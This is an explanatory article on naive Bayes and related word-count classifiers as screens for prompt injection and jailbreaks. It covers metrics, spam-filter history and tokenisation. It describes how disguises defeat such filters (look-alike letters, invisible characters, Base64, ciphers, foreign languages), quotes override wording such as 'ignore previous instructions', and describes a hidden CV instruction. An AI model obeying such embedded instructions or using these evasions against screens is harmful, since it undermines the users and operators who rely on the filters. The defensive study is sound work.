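# Naive Bayes text classifiers as first-line screens for adversarial prompts

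## Adversarial prompts and the filters that screen them

A naive Bayes text classifier sorts texts into classes by the words they contain. It counts how often each word occurs in each class of examples that people have already labelled, then scores a new text by how well its words fit each class. The method is old, needs little compute, and is best known from e-mail spam filters. It can also check text for adversarial prompts before the text reaches a large language model, a system that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or a piece of one). An adversarial prompt is text written to make the model act against its instructions or its safety rules.

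### One stream of text

A company that builds a product on a language model usually writes instructions for it, such as "answer questions about our recipes", and joins them to whatever the user types. The model receives the result as one sequence of tokens. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) describes how developers divide that sequence with role tags, which label a stretch of text as coming from the application, the user, the model itself or a tool such as a web browser. The model should give the application's instructions priority over a user's message and treat text from a web page as information rather than commands, but nothing in the system forces it to respect the tags.

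Prompt injection looks much like SQL injection, an attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Developers fixed SQL injection with parameterised queries, which specify in advance which part of the input is data. David C (2025) argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a blog post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, that there may be no such fix for language models, because they don't distinguish data from instructions and only predict the next token.

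Researchers can measure how well models keep instructions and data apart, for example by observing their behaviour. *ASIDE* (2025) used 9,160 pairs of instructions and data, and inserted an unrelated instruction into one part or the other. A model scores well if it follows the inserted instruction when it appears among the instructions and ignores it when it appears in the data.

Another way is to examine a model's internal states. *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) did this for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a small open model, on 300 instruction texts and 300 user texts. The statistical distance between the two groups rose from about 0.61 at the input layer to about 0.91 at layer 8, then shrank through the later layers. The test covered only one model, in compressed form, and the two groups of text came from different corpora, so some of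 the distance may reflect subject and style rather than role.

To get around that difficulty, Ye and colleagues wrapped identical passages of web text in different role tags and trained a simple classifier to identify the tag using only the model's internal states. They then applied it to text whose style and tag disagreed. The classifier's results followed style rather than tag, so text that sounded like a user's was classified as user text even under a tool's tag. The measured confusion also predicted whether attacks would succeed. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent (a model that acts through tools) leak data, attacks succeeded 2% of the time where confusion was lowest and 70% where it was highest.

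An attack that works partly because of how it sounds exposes a weakness in the models, but it may also be slightly easier for a word-counting filter to catch, because some of what makes it work is in its wording.

### Prompt injection and jailbreaks

Prompt injection is text from a user or a document that tries to override the instructions an application gave its model. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine-learning systems, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) uses the term for attacks that exploit the way an application joins untrusted input to a prompt from a more trusted party.

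In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the user. For example, a user might tell a recipe assistant to forget about cooking and write a poem about football. If the assistant writes the poem, the user's instructions have overridden the developer's, though in this case the result is harmless.

In indirect prompt injection, the attacker does not use the application directly. NIST points out that the attacker is a third party who controls something the model will read, and that the victim is often the application's own user. Greshake and colleagues described this kind of attack in *Not what you've signed up for* (2023). David C gives the example of a recruiter who has a model score CVs against a job description, and a candidate who hides a line in the CV telling the model to approve it. The recruiter may never learn that the line was there.

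A jailbreak is a prompt designed to make a model produce output that its safety training is meant to prevent. For example, after a chatbot refuses a request, a user might rephrase it as a scene in a story, hoping that the model will treat the answer as fiction. A jailbreak doesn't have to involve an application or a second party's instructions, because the user is trying to get past the model's own training.

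Sources disagree about whether jailbreaking is a form of prompt injection. OWASP's *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection* (2025), an entry in a widely used list of security risks, treats it as one. The software developer Simon Willison (2024) had already complained about people mixing the two up, arguing that they are not the same thing. The term "adversarial prompt" covers both, which suits a filter that has to catch both. The distinction still matters when collecting training examples, since a classifier trained only on jailbreaks is unlikely to recognise a prompt injection such as a doctored CV.

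### Where the filter stands

A filter scores each prompt, and the system compares the score with a threshold to decide what to do. In the simplest arrangement, it blocks prompts that score above the threshold and passes the rest. *Analysis of LLMs Against Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) also lists gentler responses, such as asking the user to clarify or removing the suspicious portion before passing the text on. The system can also send a doubtful prompt to a guard model, a neural classifier or language model that judges prompts but uses more compute. A screen is a classifier that uses little compute and runs before any more demanding model, usually so that the later model doesn't have to process most of the prompts.

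*On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls input-level detection the first opportunity to identify malicious input, since it happens before the agent has done any reasoning. This opportunity recurs with agents, because every web page or file that a tool returns is new input. In the test set-up in *RAISED* (2026), Prompt Guard 2, an 86-million-parameter guard model from Meta, checks each tool response separately. If the response's safety score falls below 0.5, the system replaces the whole response with a short notice that it has omitted the data, and the agent continues without it. A naive Bayes screen could check tool responses at the same point. The drawback of replacing whole responses is that the agent loses an entire page because of one suspicious line.

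*PIDS-Bench* (Shire and Kim, 2026), a benchmark for prompt-injection detectors, defines the detector as stateless. It receives a single string, returns a score or a verdict, and stores nothing between inputs.

A prompt filter has no access to the model's reply, so it cannot detect whether an attack would have worked. Shire and Kim therefore count an attack as successful if it gets past the filter, regardless of how the model responds. Many prompts that get past a filter will fail against the model, so the filter's misses overstate the damage.

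A filter that scores messages one at a time also lacks the earlier turns of the conversation. NIST describes attacks that unfold over several messages, each of which seems harmless when read alone, so such a filter may flag none of them.

The string does not reliably show who wrote it, so a sentence from a known attack gets the same score whether a stranger hid it in a web page or a security lecturer pasted it into a question about how such attacks work. A developer can supply some of the missing context, for instance by joining the last few turns into one string or setting a separate threshold for tool responses. The training examples then need to have the same form, or the scores in use will not be comparable to those in testing.

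A filter's mistakes are also hard to undo. Shire and Kim write that a user can sometimes overcome a model's refusal by rephrasing an innocent request, but that a blocked prompt never reaches the model.

### Counting the errors

A filter can miss attacks or flag harmless prompts, so measuring its performance takes more than one number. In a hypothetical example, 100 prompts arrive, of which 10 are attacks and 90 are harmless, and the filter flags 17.

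| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Harmless prompts | 9 | 81 | 90 |
| Total | 17 | 83 | 100 |

Recall is the share of attacks the filter flags, here 8 of 10, or 80%. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless prompts it flags, here 9 of 90, or 10%. Precision is the share of flagged prompts that are attacks, here 8 of 17, or about 47%.

This filter handles nine in ten harmless prompts correctly, yet more than half of its alarms are false because harmless prompts far outnumber attacks. Recall and the false-positive rate are each calculated from a single row of the table, so they don't depend on the mix of traffic, but precision does because it is calculated from a column that includes both attacks and harmless prompts. If the same filter received 50 attacks and 50 harmless prompts, it would flag 40 of the attacks and 5 of the harmless prompts,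 for a precision of 89%.

Readers therefore need to know what share of the test prompts were attacks to interpret a precision figure. That share is usually far smaller in real traffic than in a test set, which is why *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (2025) says that a detector needs an extremely low false-positive rate to be useful, and that many existing detectors have rates that are too high.

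### From junk mail to prompts

Both the measures and the method were used earlier in e-mail filtering. In *Better Bayesian Filtering*, Graham traces the first papers on Bayesian spam filtering to a 1998 conference, where Pantel and Lin presented one and a group from Microsoft Research presented another.

In the better-known Microsoft paper, *A Bayesian Approach to Filtering Junk E-Mail*, Sahami, Dumais and colleagues (1998) trained a naive Bayes classifier on 1,538 messages and tested it on 251 later ones. They judged losing a real message to be far worse than reading a junk one, so their filter labeled a message junk only when it computed a probability above 99.9% that the message was junk. Using only the words in the messages, it caught 94.3% of the junk, with a precision of 97.1%.

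They also ran a trial closer to daily use. They trained the filter on 2,593 messages from one person's mail of the previous year, then tested it on the 222 that arrived the following week. It caught 36 of the 45 junk messages and flagged 3 of the 177 legitimate ones, for a recall of 80%, a false-positive rate of 1.7% and a precision of 92%. One of the 3 false alarms was a piece of junk mail that someone had forwarded with a remark inviting the recipient to look at it, so a legitimate message contained the words of spam. A prompt filter can make the same mistake when a lecturer pastes an attack into a question.

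The idea became popular four years later. In *A Plan for Spam*, Graham (2002) describes spending six months writing rules against particular features of spam before he tried counting words instead, in about 4,000 spam messages and 4,000 others. His filter then missed fewer than 5 spams in 1,000, with no false positives. By his account, Pantel and Lin's filter had caught 92% of spam, with 1.16% false positives. Graham acknowledged that these were his own results on his own mail. In an interview published by the computing association USENIX, he said he had not invented the technique and took credit only for a variant that worked well and was easy to implement.

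SpamBayes, a Python program first released in September 2002, built on the essay and added a third verdict, "unsure", for messages that scored high as both spam and legitimate mail, or low as both. SpamAssassin, which dates from 2001, worked mainly by rules, each worth points towards a threshold, and reinforced them with a Bayesian classifier trained on the user's own mail.

Most of the spam-filtering method applies to prompts unchanged, including the labelled examples, word counts, score and threshold. SpamBayes's "unsure" category suits prompts particularly well, because a doubtful prompt can go to a guard model, whereas a doubtful e-mail had to wait for a person to check it.

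Spam filters can use evidence from outside a message's wording, but this evidence carries over poorly to prompts. When Sahami and colleagues added about 35 hand-picked phrases to the words, recall stayed at 94.3%. When they added about 20 features from outside the wording, such as the type of domain the sender wrote from, recall rose to 98.3% and precision reached 100%. Graham's filter also read the message headers, which a prompt that arrives as a bare string lacks. His filter had the further advantage of serving one person. Graham received a lot of mail about the programming language Lisp and no spam that mentioned it, so the word almost guaranteed that a message was legitimate. An application with thousands of users has no such private vocabulary.

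Spam and adversarial prompts differ most in who has to understand them. Graham was optimistic about filters because spammers "have to deliver their message" to a person, who must then want to buy something. He expected filters to reduce the sales pitch to a bland line and a link, which hardly anyone would click. An adversarial prompt does not have to appeal to a person. NIST describes a class of jailbreaks that put a request into a form that safety training did not cover but that the model can still interpret. A person might take such a text for gibberish and delete it, and it no longer contains the words a filter would have counted.

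David C argues that there are endless ways to rephrase an attack to get past filters that block known phrases. A naive Bayes classifier is less brittle than a list of phrases because it adds up evidence from many words rather than depending on any one, but its only evidence is still the words in the prompt.

Spam and adversarial prompts also differ in how many messages must get through. By Graham's figures, spam drew at most 15 responses per million messages, so a filter that stopped most of it could make spamming unprofitable. Someone who wants one agent to leak one file needs only one success. If a filter has 80% recall, on average one in five attempts of the kind it was tested on will get through.

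## How a prompt becomes word counts, and what encoding does to them

Software must turn a prompt into numbers before a naive Bayes classifier can process it. *Feature extraction*, a chapter in the manual for the widely used Python library scikit-learn, describes the usual steps. They are the same for logistic regression, a classifier that learns one weight for each feature and adds up the weights of the features a text contains. Neither classifier can recover information that these steps discard.

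### From string to vector

The first step is normalisation, which replaces variants of a character with a standard one. Computers store text as numbered characters, and Unicode, the standard that assigns the numbers, has several characters for what a person would call the same letter. Besides the ordinary "a", it has a wide one for East Asian typesetting and a bold one for mathematics, and to a program these are as different as "a" and "z". The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Normalization Forms* (2026) describes four forms of normalisation. One of them, NFKC, changes wide letters and font variants to plain letters, the single character "ﬁ" to "f" and "i", and a superscript 5 to an ordinary 5.

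Lower-casing then merges "Ignore" at the start of a sentence with "ignore" in the middle of one. It also removes the difference between a request typed normally and one typed in capitals.

Next, a tokeniser splits the string into tokens, which in a word counter are usually whole words. The default tokeniser in scikit-learn keeps words of at least two characters and throws away punctuation. It splits "we've" into "we" and "ve", and turns "don't" into "don" because the "t" is too short.

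During training, the program lists every distinct token in the training prompts and gives each one a position. This list, the vocabulary, stays fixed afterwards. Every later prompt becomes a row of numbers, one for each word in the vocabulary. By scikit-learn's estimate, a collection of 10,000 e-mails contains around 100,000 different words, and any one e-mail uses 100 to 1,000 of them, so nearly all the numbers in a row are zeros. Software stores only the non-zero ones, which is one reason the method needs so few computing resources.

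Each place can hold the count of its word in the prompt. Programmers call the result a bag of words because it records how often each word occurs but not where. A simpler variant, the presence flag, records 1 if the word occurs and 0 if it doesn't.

Suppose the vocabulary has only eight words (and, follow, ignore, instructions, previous, recipe, the, your) and the prompt is "Ignore the salt and follow the recipe." The tokeniser produces seven tokens, but "salt" is not in the vocabulary, so it is not counted. The counts of the remaining words form the vector (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 2, 0). The presence flags are the same except that "the" gets 1 instead of 2.

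With raw counts, common words such as "the" can drown out rarer and more informative ones. TF-IDF, short for "term frequency times inverse document frequency", reduces their influence. For a word *t* in a prompt *d*:

tf-idf(*t*, *d*) = tf(*t*, *d*) × idf(*t*)

idf(*t*) = ln((1 + *n*) / (1 + df(*t*))) + 1

Here tf is the count of the word in the prompt, *n* is the number of training prompts, and df is the number of training prompts that contain the word. A word that occurs in every training prompt has an idf of exactly 1, and rarer words have higher values. By default, scikit-learn then divides each prompt's row by the square root of the sum of its squared values, which puts long and short prompts on the same scale.

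The table applies this to the example, with an invented training set of 999 prompts, a size that keeps the fractions round.

| Word | Count | Training prompts containing it | idf | Final weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| and | 1 | 499 | 1.69 | 0.21 |
| follow | 1 | 49 | 4.00 | 0.49 |
| ignore | 1 | 99 | 3.30 | 0.40 |
| instructions | 0 | 99 | 3.30 | 0 |
| previous | 0 | 49 | 4.00 | 0 |
| recipe | 1 | 9 | 5.61 | 0.68 |
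| the | 2 | 799 | 1.22 | 0.30 |
| your | 0 | 249 | 2.39 | 0 |

"The" occurs twice but now weighs less than "ignore". The heaviest word is "recipe", which has nothing to do with attacks, because TF-IDF doesn't use the labels and gives rare words more weight. The classifier still has to learn which rare words matter. TF-IDF values also tend to be noisy in very short texts, where presence flags are more stable, according to the scikit-learn documentation. Many prompts are only a sentence long, so both encodings are worth trying.

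Some developers also delete "stop words", very common words such as "the" and "and", before counting. This is risky because popular lists include words that are informative for some tasks, such as "computer", and usually include "not".

A program can keep some of the word order by counting n-grams, which are runs of *n* consecutive tokens. Pairs are the usual choice, but they enlarge the vocabulary quickly. In scikit-learn's toy collection of four short sentences, adding pairs to single words increases the number of features from 9 to 21.

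Akinrele and Gowda (2026), in *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent*, built a typical pipeline of this kind. They applied NFKC normalization, collapsed repeated spaces, and trained logistic regression on the TF-IDF weights of single words and word pairs, with the vocabulary capped at 20,000 terms. They kept stop words and punctuation because both might carry cues. The vocabulary was limited to terms that appeared in their 694 training prompts.

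### What the counts leave out

The instructions "Stir the sauce, do not boil the milk" and "Boil the milk, do not stir the sauce" have opposite meanings but contain the same eight words, so their bags of words are identical. A classifier that uses only these word counts must give both the same score, however many examples it trains on.

Word pairs do separate them, because the first sentence contains "not boil" and the second "not stir", though the two still share five of their seven pairs. But a pair links a word only to its neighbour, so in "do not ever boil the milk" no pair contains both "not" and "boil". Longer n-grams can link words that are further apart, though any particular run of five words is so rare that the training set may not contain it.

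A statement and a question can also have the same word-count vector, as in scikit-learn's example of "This is the first document" and "Is this the first document?" Counting pairs of adjacent words distinguishes them, because only the question contains "is this".

Quotation is harder to recover. The default tokeniser deletes quotation marks, so a quoted instruction has the same features as a direct one. If the marks were kept as tokens, one could tell that the text contains a quotation, but not which words are inside it. Akinrele and Gowda leave punctuation in the text, but this matters only if the tokeniser then turns it into tokens.

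Larger n-grams don't solve this problem. The sentence "The sign in the kitchen reads: close the oven door" contains every word, pair and triple in the command "close the oven door". A text that quotes an attack in full has all of the attack's features plus those of the framing words. Its score can be lower than the attack's only if the classifier has learned to treat framing words such as "the sign reads" as evidence of harmless text, and an attacker can use those ordinary words too. A word-count classifier therefore can't directly represent the difference between commanding and describing, and can at best use a few words that tend to occur with one or the other.

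### Disguised text and unfamiliar languages

An attacker can also disguise a prompt so that its words no longer match the filter's vocabulary but the model behind the filter still understands it. *SoK* (2026), a classification of prompt-injection techniques, attributes the success of such disguises to the gap between what defences inspect, which is often only plain, mostly English text, and what the model can decode, translate or piece together. The gap can widen as models improve, because a model that learns another language or cipher can follow instructions in it, while the filter's vocabulary stays the same.

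Altered spelling is the simplest case. Replacing one letter of "ignore" with a digit produces a different token. Unless that spelling occurred in training, it isn't in the vocabulary, and the program discards it as it discarded "salt". The whole-word feature for "ignore" falls from 1 to 0.

Look-alike letters have the same effect, and a person reading the prompt can't spot them. Cyrillic has letters that look identical to the Latin "a", "e" and "o" but have different Unicode numbers. A word containing one looks normal on a screen but matches nothing in the vocabulary.

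Changes in spacing alter how the tokeniser splits text. Putting spaces between all the letters of a word leaves the default tokeniser with single characters, which it drops. Deleting the spaces between words produces one long token that no training prompt contained. An invisible character, such as Unicode's zero-width space, splits a word without leaving a visible gap, so "ignore" may become "ig" and "nore". *SoK* also lists attacks written entirely in invisible characters. The default tokeniser extracts nothing from these, so the features describe only the visible text around them.

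An encoding rewrites the whole message. Base64, which programmers use to send files as plain characters, turns a sentence into an unbroken string of letters and digits, which a word counter treats as one or a few very long words. A Caesar cipher shifts every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. It keeps the spaces, so the word count stays the same, but hardly any of the words match those the classifier learned in training.

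If the vocabulary was built from English prompts, an ordinary request in a foreign language such as German is a series of unknown words with an occasional name or loanword, even without any encoding. Chinese and Japanese add a further difficulty because they don't put spaces between words, so a tokeniser that relies on spaces and punctuation may treat a whole clause as one token.

In each case, the classifier computes its score from the known tokens that remain. If none remain, the prompt has the same vector as an empty string.

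Hashing removes the need for a fixed vocabulary, but it doesn't tell the classifier anything useful about words missing from the training data. The program runs each word through a formula that assigns it to one of, say, a million columns, instead of looking it up in a list. An unknown word therefore gets a column, but usually one that no training word used, so the classifier has learned nothing about it. If a training word did use that column, the unknown word gets that word's weight by accident.

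In *Adversarial Robustness in Smishing Detection*, Chiuseni, Bahizire and colleagues (2026) measured how much disguises weaken detection. They used text messages instead of prompts, with 27,037 messages in English and Swahili, of which 356 were phishing. They trained two classifiers on TF-IDF features, a random forest and XGBoost, which both combine many decision trees. They also trained two multilingual neural models, mBERT and XLM-RoBERTa. A language model then disguised the messages at three strengths by altering characters, changing the spacing, or translating key phrases between the two languages. The table gives F1 scores, which combine precision and recall in one number between 0 and 1, for the highest strength.

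| Classifier | Undisguised | Altered characters | Altered spacing | Switched language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest on TF-IDF | 0.94 | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.28 |
| XGBoost on TF-IDF | 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.67 |
| mBERT | 0.94 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.92 |
| XLM-RoBERTa | 0.96 | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.91 |

The comparison favours the two TF-IDF classifiers, because Chiuseni and colleagues tested them with disguises placed at random in the message, but tested each neural model by altering the tokens it attended to most. Untargeted disguises lowered the neural models' F1 by less than 3%, probably because these models split an unfamiliar word into smaller pieces in their vocabulary instead of dropping it.

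The test did not include naive Bayes, and the test set held only about 71 phishing messages, so the exact figures are not very reliable. Naive Bayes would probably also do worse on disguised messages, because it would receive the same nearly empty feature vectors. It might do better than a decision tree when the disguise is partial, since a tree can depend heavily on a few words. The lightest character changes lowered the random forest's score only from 0.94 to 0.89, but medium-strength changes lowered it to 0.43. An attacker therefore gains little by altering only a word or two.

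### Restoring the characters

NFKC normalisation undoes some disguises with very little computation. It converts wide letters, circled letters and mathematical fonts to plain letters. The Unicode Consortium specifies that normalisation doesn't change text made only of ASCII characters, the basic set of unaccented letters, digits and punctuation. NFKC therefore leaves Base64 strings and words spelled with digits for letters unchanged. It also doesn't convert a Cyrillic "а", because Unicode treats it as a separate letter rather than a variant of the Latin one, and it doesn't remove zero-width spaces.

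The Unicode Consortium warns against applying NFKC blindly, because it can erase distinctions that matter. For example, it turns 2⁵ into 25. An application can avoid harm from this by normalising a copy for the filter and sending the original to the model. If it sends the normalised text instead, a model used as a mathematics tutor will get wrong questions.

The Unicode Consortium covers look-alike letters in a separate standard, *Unicode Security Mechanisms* (2023), which has procedures for confusable characters and for text that mixes scripts. The standard includes a table that maps characters to others they resemble. The blogger paultendo, in *confusables.txt and NFKC disagree on 31 characters*, counts about 6,565 characters in the table and stresses that it is meant to detect look-alikes, not to clean text. In the intended procedure, which the same blogger describes in *A threat model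 for Unicode identifier spoofing*, a program converts each of two strings to a "skeleton" and compares the results. A screen could convert its vocabulary in advance and then look up the skeleton of each unknown word.

Replacing every letter that resembles a Latin one with its Latin look-alike would garble legitimate Russian and Greek text. Replacing letters only in words that mix two alphabets avoids most of this damage, because ordinary words rarely mix alphabets. This restriction misses words that an attacker can spell entirely with look-alikes from one non-Latin alphabet.

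Invisible characters are easy to delete, and Akinrele and Gowda did so in hand-written rules that they ran alongside their classifiers. The advice about copies is reversed here, because if the application deletes these characters only from the filter's copy, a message written in them still reaches the model without the filter checking it. The application should send the model the cleaned text too, or treat a long run of invisible characters as suspicious. Deletion can also damage legitimate text, because Persian and several Indian scripts use zero-width characters to control how letters join, and many emoji depend on them.

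### Character n-grams

Mapping tables repair only the substitutions someone has listed. The program can also count character n-grams, which are short runs of characters, instead of whole words. This makes the features less sensitive to substitutions.

The word "ignore" has four trigrams, or runs of three characters: ign, gno, nor and ore. Changing the "n" leaves only "ore", and changing the "o" leaves only "ign". Either way, a quarter of the word's trigrams survive, while the whole-word feature disappears. If the program also counts the space on either side of the word as a character, three of six trigrams survive.

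Longer words keep more of their trigrams when one letter changes, because the change can destroy at most three. "Instructions" has ten, so it keeps at least seven. Repeated changes quickly remove this advantage, since altering every third letter is enough to break every trigram. In "ignore", that takes just two substitutions. Shorter runs are less easily broken. In scikit-learn's example, "words" and the misspelling "wprds" together contain eight different two-character runs, counting the surrounding spaces, and share four of them.

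The surviving fragments are weaker evidence than the whole word. "Ore" also occurs in "more", "store" and "before", and "ign" occurs in "design" and "foreign", so a classifier with only these fragments can't be nearly as confident as one with "ignore". Using trigrams also means more counting, because a prompt has almost as many trigrams as characters, several times as many as it has words. With 26 letters and a space, there are 19,683 possible trigrams and over 14 million possible runs of five. Most never occur, and the classifier still needs far less computation than a neural model.

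Character n-grams help most with misspellings, word endings and missing spaces, and they are useful for languages written without spaces between words. They help little against a cipher, which changes every letter. A screen could use both whole words and character n-grams to keep the precision of whole words where the text is clean.

### Decoding before scoring

Another repair is to have the program find strings that could be Base64, decode them, and score the result along with the original text. Decoding must happen before lower-casing because Base64 is case-sensitive, so a lower-cased string decodes to nonsense.

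"Document" is a valid Base64 string, as is any run of eight letters, so the program has to decode a candidate and check whether the result is readable. Reversing digit-for-letter spelling can garble text that was already readable. If the program turns every 3 into an "e", "3 eggs" becomes "e eggs". Some digits are also ambiguous, since a 1 could stand for "i" or "l". It is safer to score the original and decoded versions separately and use the higher score.

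Each extra version is another chance to flag a harmless prompt. If a filter wrongly flags 2% of harmless texts and the program scores five versions of each prompt, the combined false-positive rate could reach 10%, though it will normally be lower because the versions share many words. Decoders also handle only the encodings their developers included. *Broken-Token* (Zychlinski and Kainan, 2025) cites research on multi-layered ciphers invented specifically for jailbreaks, which a fixed set of decoders would not cover. Translating every foreign-language prompt into English would extend the approach to other languages, but it requires a translation model, so the screen would no longer run on little compute.

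### Disguised examples in training

A developer can also leave the disguises in place and train on them. If an altered spelling of "ignore" occurs in enough training attacks, it gets its own vocabulary entry and weight. In Shire and Kim's benchmark, logistic regression on words and word pairs caught 96.5% of 405 disguised attacks this way. However, the training set included the same kinds of disguise as the test, and Shire and Kim do not claim robustness to new ones.

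That result is compatible with the collapse in the text-message study. Unlike the decision trees, Shire and Kim's classifier was trained on disguised text. The disguises may also have differed in strength, since lightly altered messages had little effect on the trees' performance as well. The two figures therefore don't show how much of the difference came from training.

At least with whole-word features, what a classifier learns from one disguise probably helps little with a new one. Three letters of "ignore" have near-identical Cyrillic twins, so those substitutions alone produce seven altered spellings, and the classifier has to learn each as a separate word. A table that maps the Cyrillic letters back to Latin ones repairs all seven. Ciphers are harder to handle because each key produces a different spelling. Under a Caesar shift of three places "ignore" becomes "ljqruh", and under a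 shift of four it becomes "mkrsvi", which a classifier trained only on the first shift would not recognize. In Base64, the same word can take three different forms depending on its position in the text, because the encoding works on three bytes at a time.

The common practice of dropping rare terms adds to the problem. Shire and Kim's classifier, for example, kept only terms that occurred in at least two training texts, so its vocabulary excluded any string found in only one. Character n-grams generalise somewhat better, because different misspellings of a word share fragments.

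To measure robustness to new disguises, a tester has to leave a whole family of disguises out of the training set, for instance by training on digit spellings and look-alike letters and testing on invisible characters. If every family is in both sets, a high score shows only that the classifier works on kinds of disguise it was trained on.

### Counting odd characters

The last repair is to treat the disguise itself as a sign of trouble, even if the program can't undo it. A developer can add features such as the share of digits inside words, the number of invisible characters, the number of words that mix alphabets, or the length of the longest token. The share of words missing from the vocabulary can also be a feature, and it needs no extra lookups because the program already looks up every word.

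Zychlinski and Kainan, of the software vendor JFrog, tested a simple statistic, the average number of characters per token. A language model's tokeniser has single tokens for common words but splits unusual strings into short pieces. In their example, a 613-character passage took 128 tokens in plain English and 294 under a Caesar cipher, so the average fell from 4.8 characters per token to 2.1. They disguised each of about 20,000 English prompts in five ways: binary code, Base64, a Caesar cipher, reversed text and digit spelling. With GPT-4o's tokeniser and a threshold of 2.92, the average separated disguised prompts from plain ones with over 99% accuracy for every disguise. The method needs no training examples of a particular cipher, so it has a better chance of catching new ones than any vocabulary-based classifier.

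Those figures come from favourable conditions. Zychlinski and Kainan seem to have chosen the thresholds on the same prompts they then scored, and they disguised each prompt in full. A short cipher inside a long prompt barely changes the average number of characters per token. For example, 50 tokens at 2.1 characters among 1,000 at 4.8 give an average of about 4.7, far above the threshold. Zychlinski and Kainan propose computing the average over a small sliding window, and illustrate this with windows of five tokens. Even then, a few look-alike letters would be harder to find, and look-alikes were not among the five disguises. The statistic also worked poorly for Chinese and Arabic, which naturally take more tokens. A second tokeniser can identify those scripts, but it does not show whether a Chinese prompt is disguised.

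Odd characters suggest encoding, which has many legitimate uses. Developers paste in certificates, log files and web addresses full of random-looking strings. The plain prompts in the test were mostly ordinary English instructions, so the error rate it measured is a poor guide to how the classifier would perform in an assistant for programmers.

Akinrele and Gowda's experiments give reason to be cautious about hand-made features. They added yes-or-no features for typical attack wording, such as references to a system prompt, to their logistic regression. On test prompts from the same sources as the training data, macro-F1 (the average of the F1 scores for attacks and for harmless prompts) rose from 0.60 to 0.64. On a set whose harmless prompts contained attack-like wording, it fell from 0.81 to 0.62, although the results varied a good deal between training splits. These features concerned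 wording, not characters, but a feature for Base64 could fail in the same way if only the attacks in the training set contain Base64. The harmless examples therefore need to include certificates, foreign names and mathematical symbols. Even then, it is better to send a prompt flagged for odd characters to a guard model than to block it.

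## How naive Bayes turns word counts into a score

Naive Bayes turns a prompt's word counts into a single score by giving each word a factor and multiplying the factors together. A word's factor depends on how often the word occurred in the training attacks and in the harmless training prompts. Multiplying the factors assumes that words occur independently of one another within each class, which is false, though the classifier often works anyway.

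### From Bayes' rule to a sum

Bayes' rule gives the probability that a prompt is an attack, given its words:

P(attack | words) = P(attack) × P(words | attack) / P(words)

The vertical bar means "given". P(attack) is the prior, the probability of an attack that the classifier assumes before it reads the prompt. The same rule gives the probability that the prompt is harmless. Dividing one by the other removes P(words), which appears in both:

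P(attack | words) / P(harmless | words) = [P(attack) / P(harmless)] × [P(words | attack) / P(words | harmless)]

The result is in odds. Odds of 3 to 1 correspond to a probability of 3/4, and odds of *o* to 1 to a probability of *o* / (1 + *o*). The last bracket is a likelihood ratio, which measures how many times more probable these words are in an attack than in a harmless prompt.

A program can't estimate that ratio for a whole prompt by counting, because almost every prompt is new. A vocabulary of 5,000 words allows 125 billion sequences of just three words. Naive Bayes avoids the problem by assuming that, within each class, every word occurs independently of the others. The probability of the whole prompt is then the product of the probabilities of its words, so the likelihood ratio is a product too:

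posterior odds = prior odds × LR(first word) × LR(second word) × … × LR(last word)

Here LR(*w*) = P(*w* | attack) / P(*w* | harmless). Domingos and Pazzani derive the same rule for attributes of any kind in *On the Optimality of the Simple Bayesian Classifier under Zero-One Loss* (1997). The method is called "naive" because it assumes that attributes are independent given the class, which they note is seldom true in practice.

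Programs normally add logarithms instead of multiplying ratios:

score = ln(prior odds) + the sum, over all words, of count(*w*) × ln LR(*w*)

A word that is more common in attacks than in harmless prompts raises the score, one that is less common in attacks lowers it, and one that is equally common in both leaves it unchanged. Logarithms also keep the product of many small probabilities from being rounded to zero. If each word of a 200-word prompt has a probability of 1 in 1,500, that product is about 10⁻⁶³⁵, which is too small for the usual 64-bit number format to represent.

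### Training by counting

The training program goes through the labelled prompts once and counts how often each word occurs in each class. Dividing a word's count by the total number of tokens in a class gives a first estimate of the word's probability in that class. The prior probability of an attack can be the share of attacks in the training set or a figure the developer chooses.

Raw counts cause trouble when a word occurs in only one class. If "simmer" occurs in some harmless training prompts but in no attacks, its estimated probability in attacks is zero, so any prompt that contains it has attack odds of zero, however many suspicious words surround it. A word found only in attacks makes the odds infinite.

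Smoothing prevents both errors by adding a small number, α, to every count:

P(*w* | class) = (count of *w* in the class + α) / (tokens in the class + α × *V*)

*V* is the number of words in the vocabulary, and the term α × *V* makes the probabilities in each class add up to 1. Setting α to 1 gives add-one smoothing, also called Laplace smoothing.

The choice of α matters more for text than for many other kinds of data. Domingos and Pazzani set the equivalent number to 1 divided by the number of training examples, which would be 0.001 for 1,000 training prompts. If both classes have the same number of tokens, a word seen once in attacks and never in harmless prompts gets a ratio of 1.001 / 0.001, or about 1,000. With add-one smoothing, the ratio is 2 / 1, or 2. One occurrence is too little evidence for a ratio of 1,000, and many words in a collection of prompts occur only once, so a classifier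 that counts words needs the heavier smoothing.

### A worked example

Take an invented training set with 10,000 tokens of attacks, 10,000 tokens of harmless prompts and a vocabulary of 5,000 words. The words "ignore", "previous" and "instructions" each occur 99 times in the attacks and 9 times in the harmless prompts. With add-one smoothing:

P(ignore | attack) = (99 + 1) / (10,000 + 5,000) = 100 / 15,000 = 1 / 150

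P(ignore | harmless) = (9 + 1) / (10,000 + 5,000) = 10 / 15,000 = 1 / 1,500

The likelihood ratio is therefore 10. The table shows the calculation for a prompt that contains these three words and "the", which occurs 499 times in each class.

| Word | Count in attacks | Count in harmless prompts | Likelihood ratio | Added to the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ignore | 99 | 9 | 10 | 2.30 |
| previous | 99 | 9 | 10 | 2.30 |
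| instructions | 99 | 9 | 10 | 2.30 |
| the | 499 | 499 | 1 | 0 |
| Whole prompt | | | 1,000 | 6.91 |

If the classifier assumes that attacks and harmless prompts are equally common, the prior odds are 1 to 1 and the posterior odds are 1,000 to 1. The probability of an attack is 1,000 / 1,001, or 99.9%.

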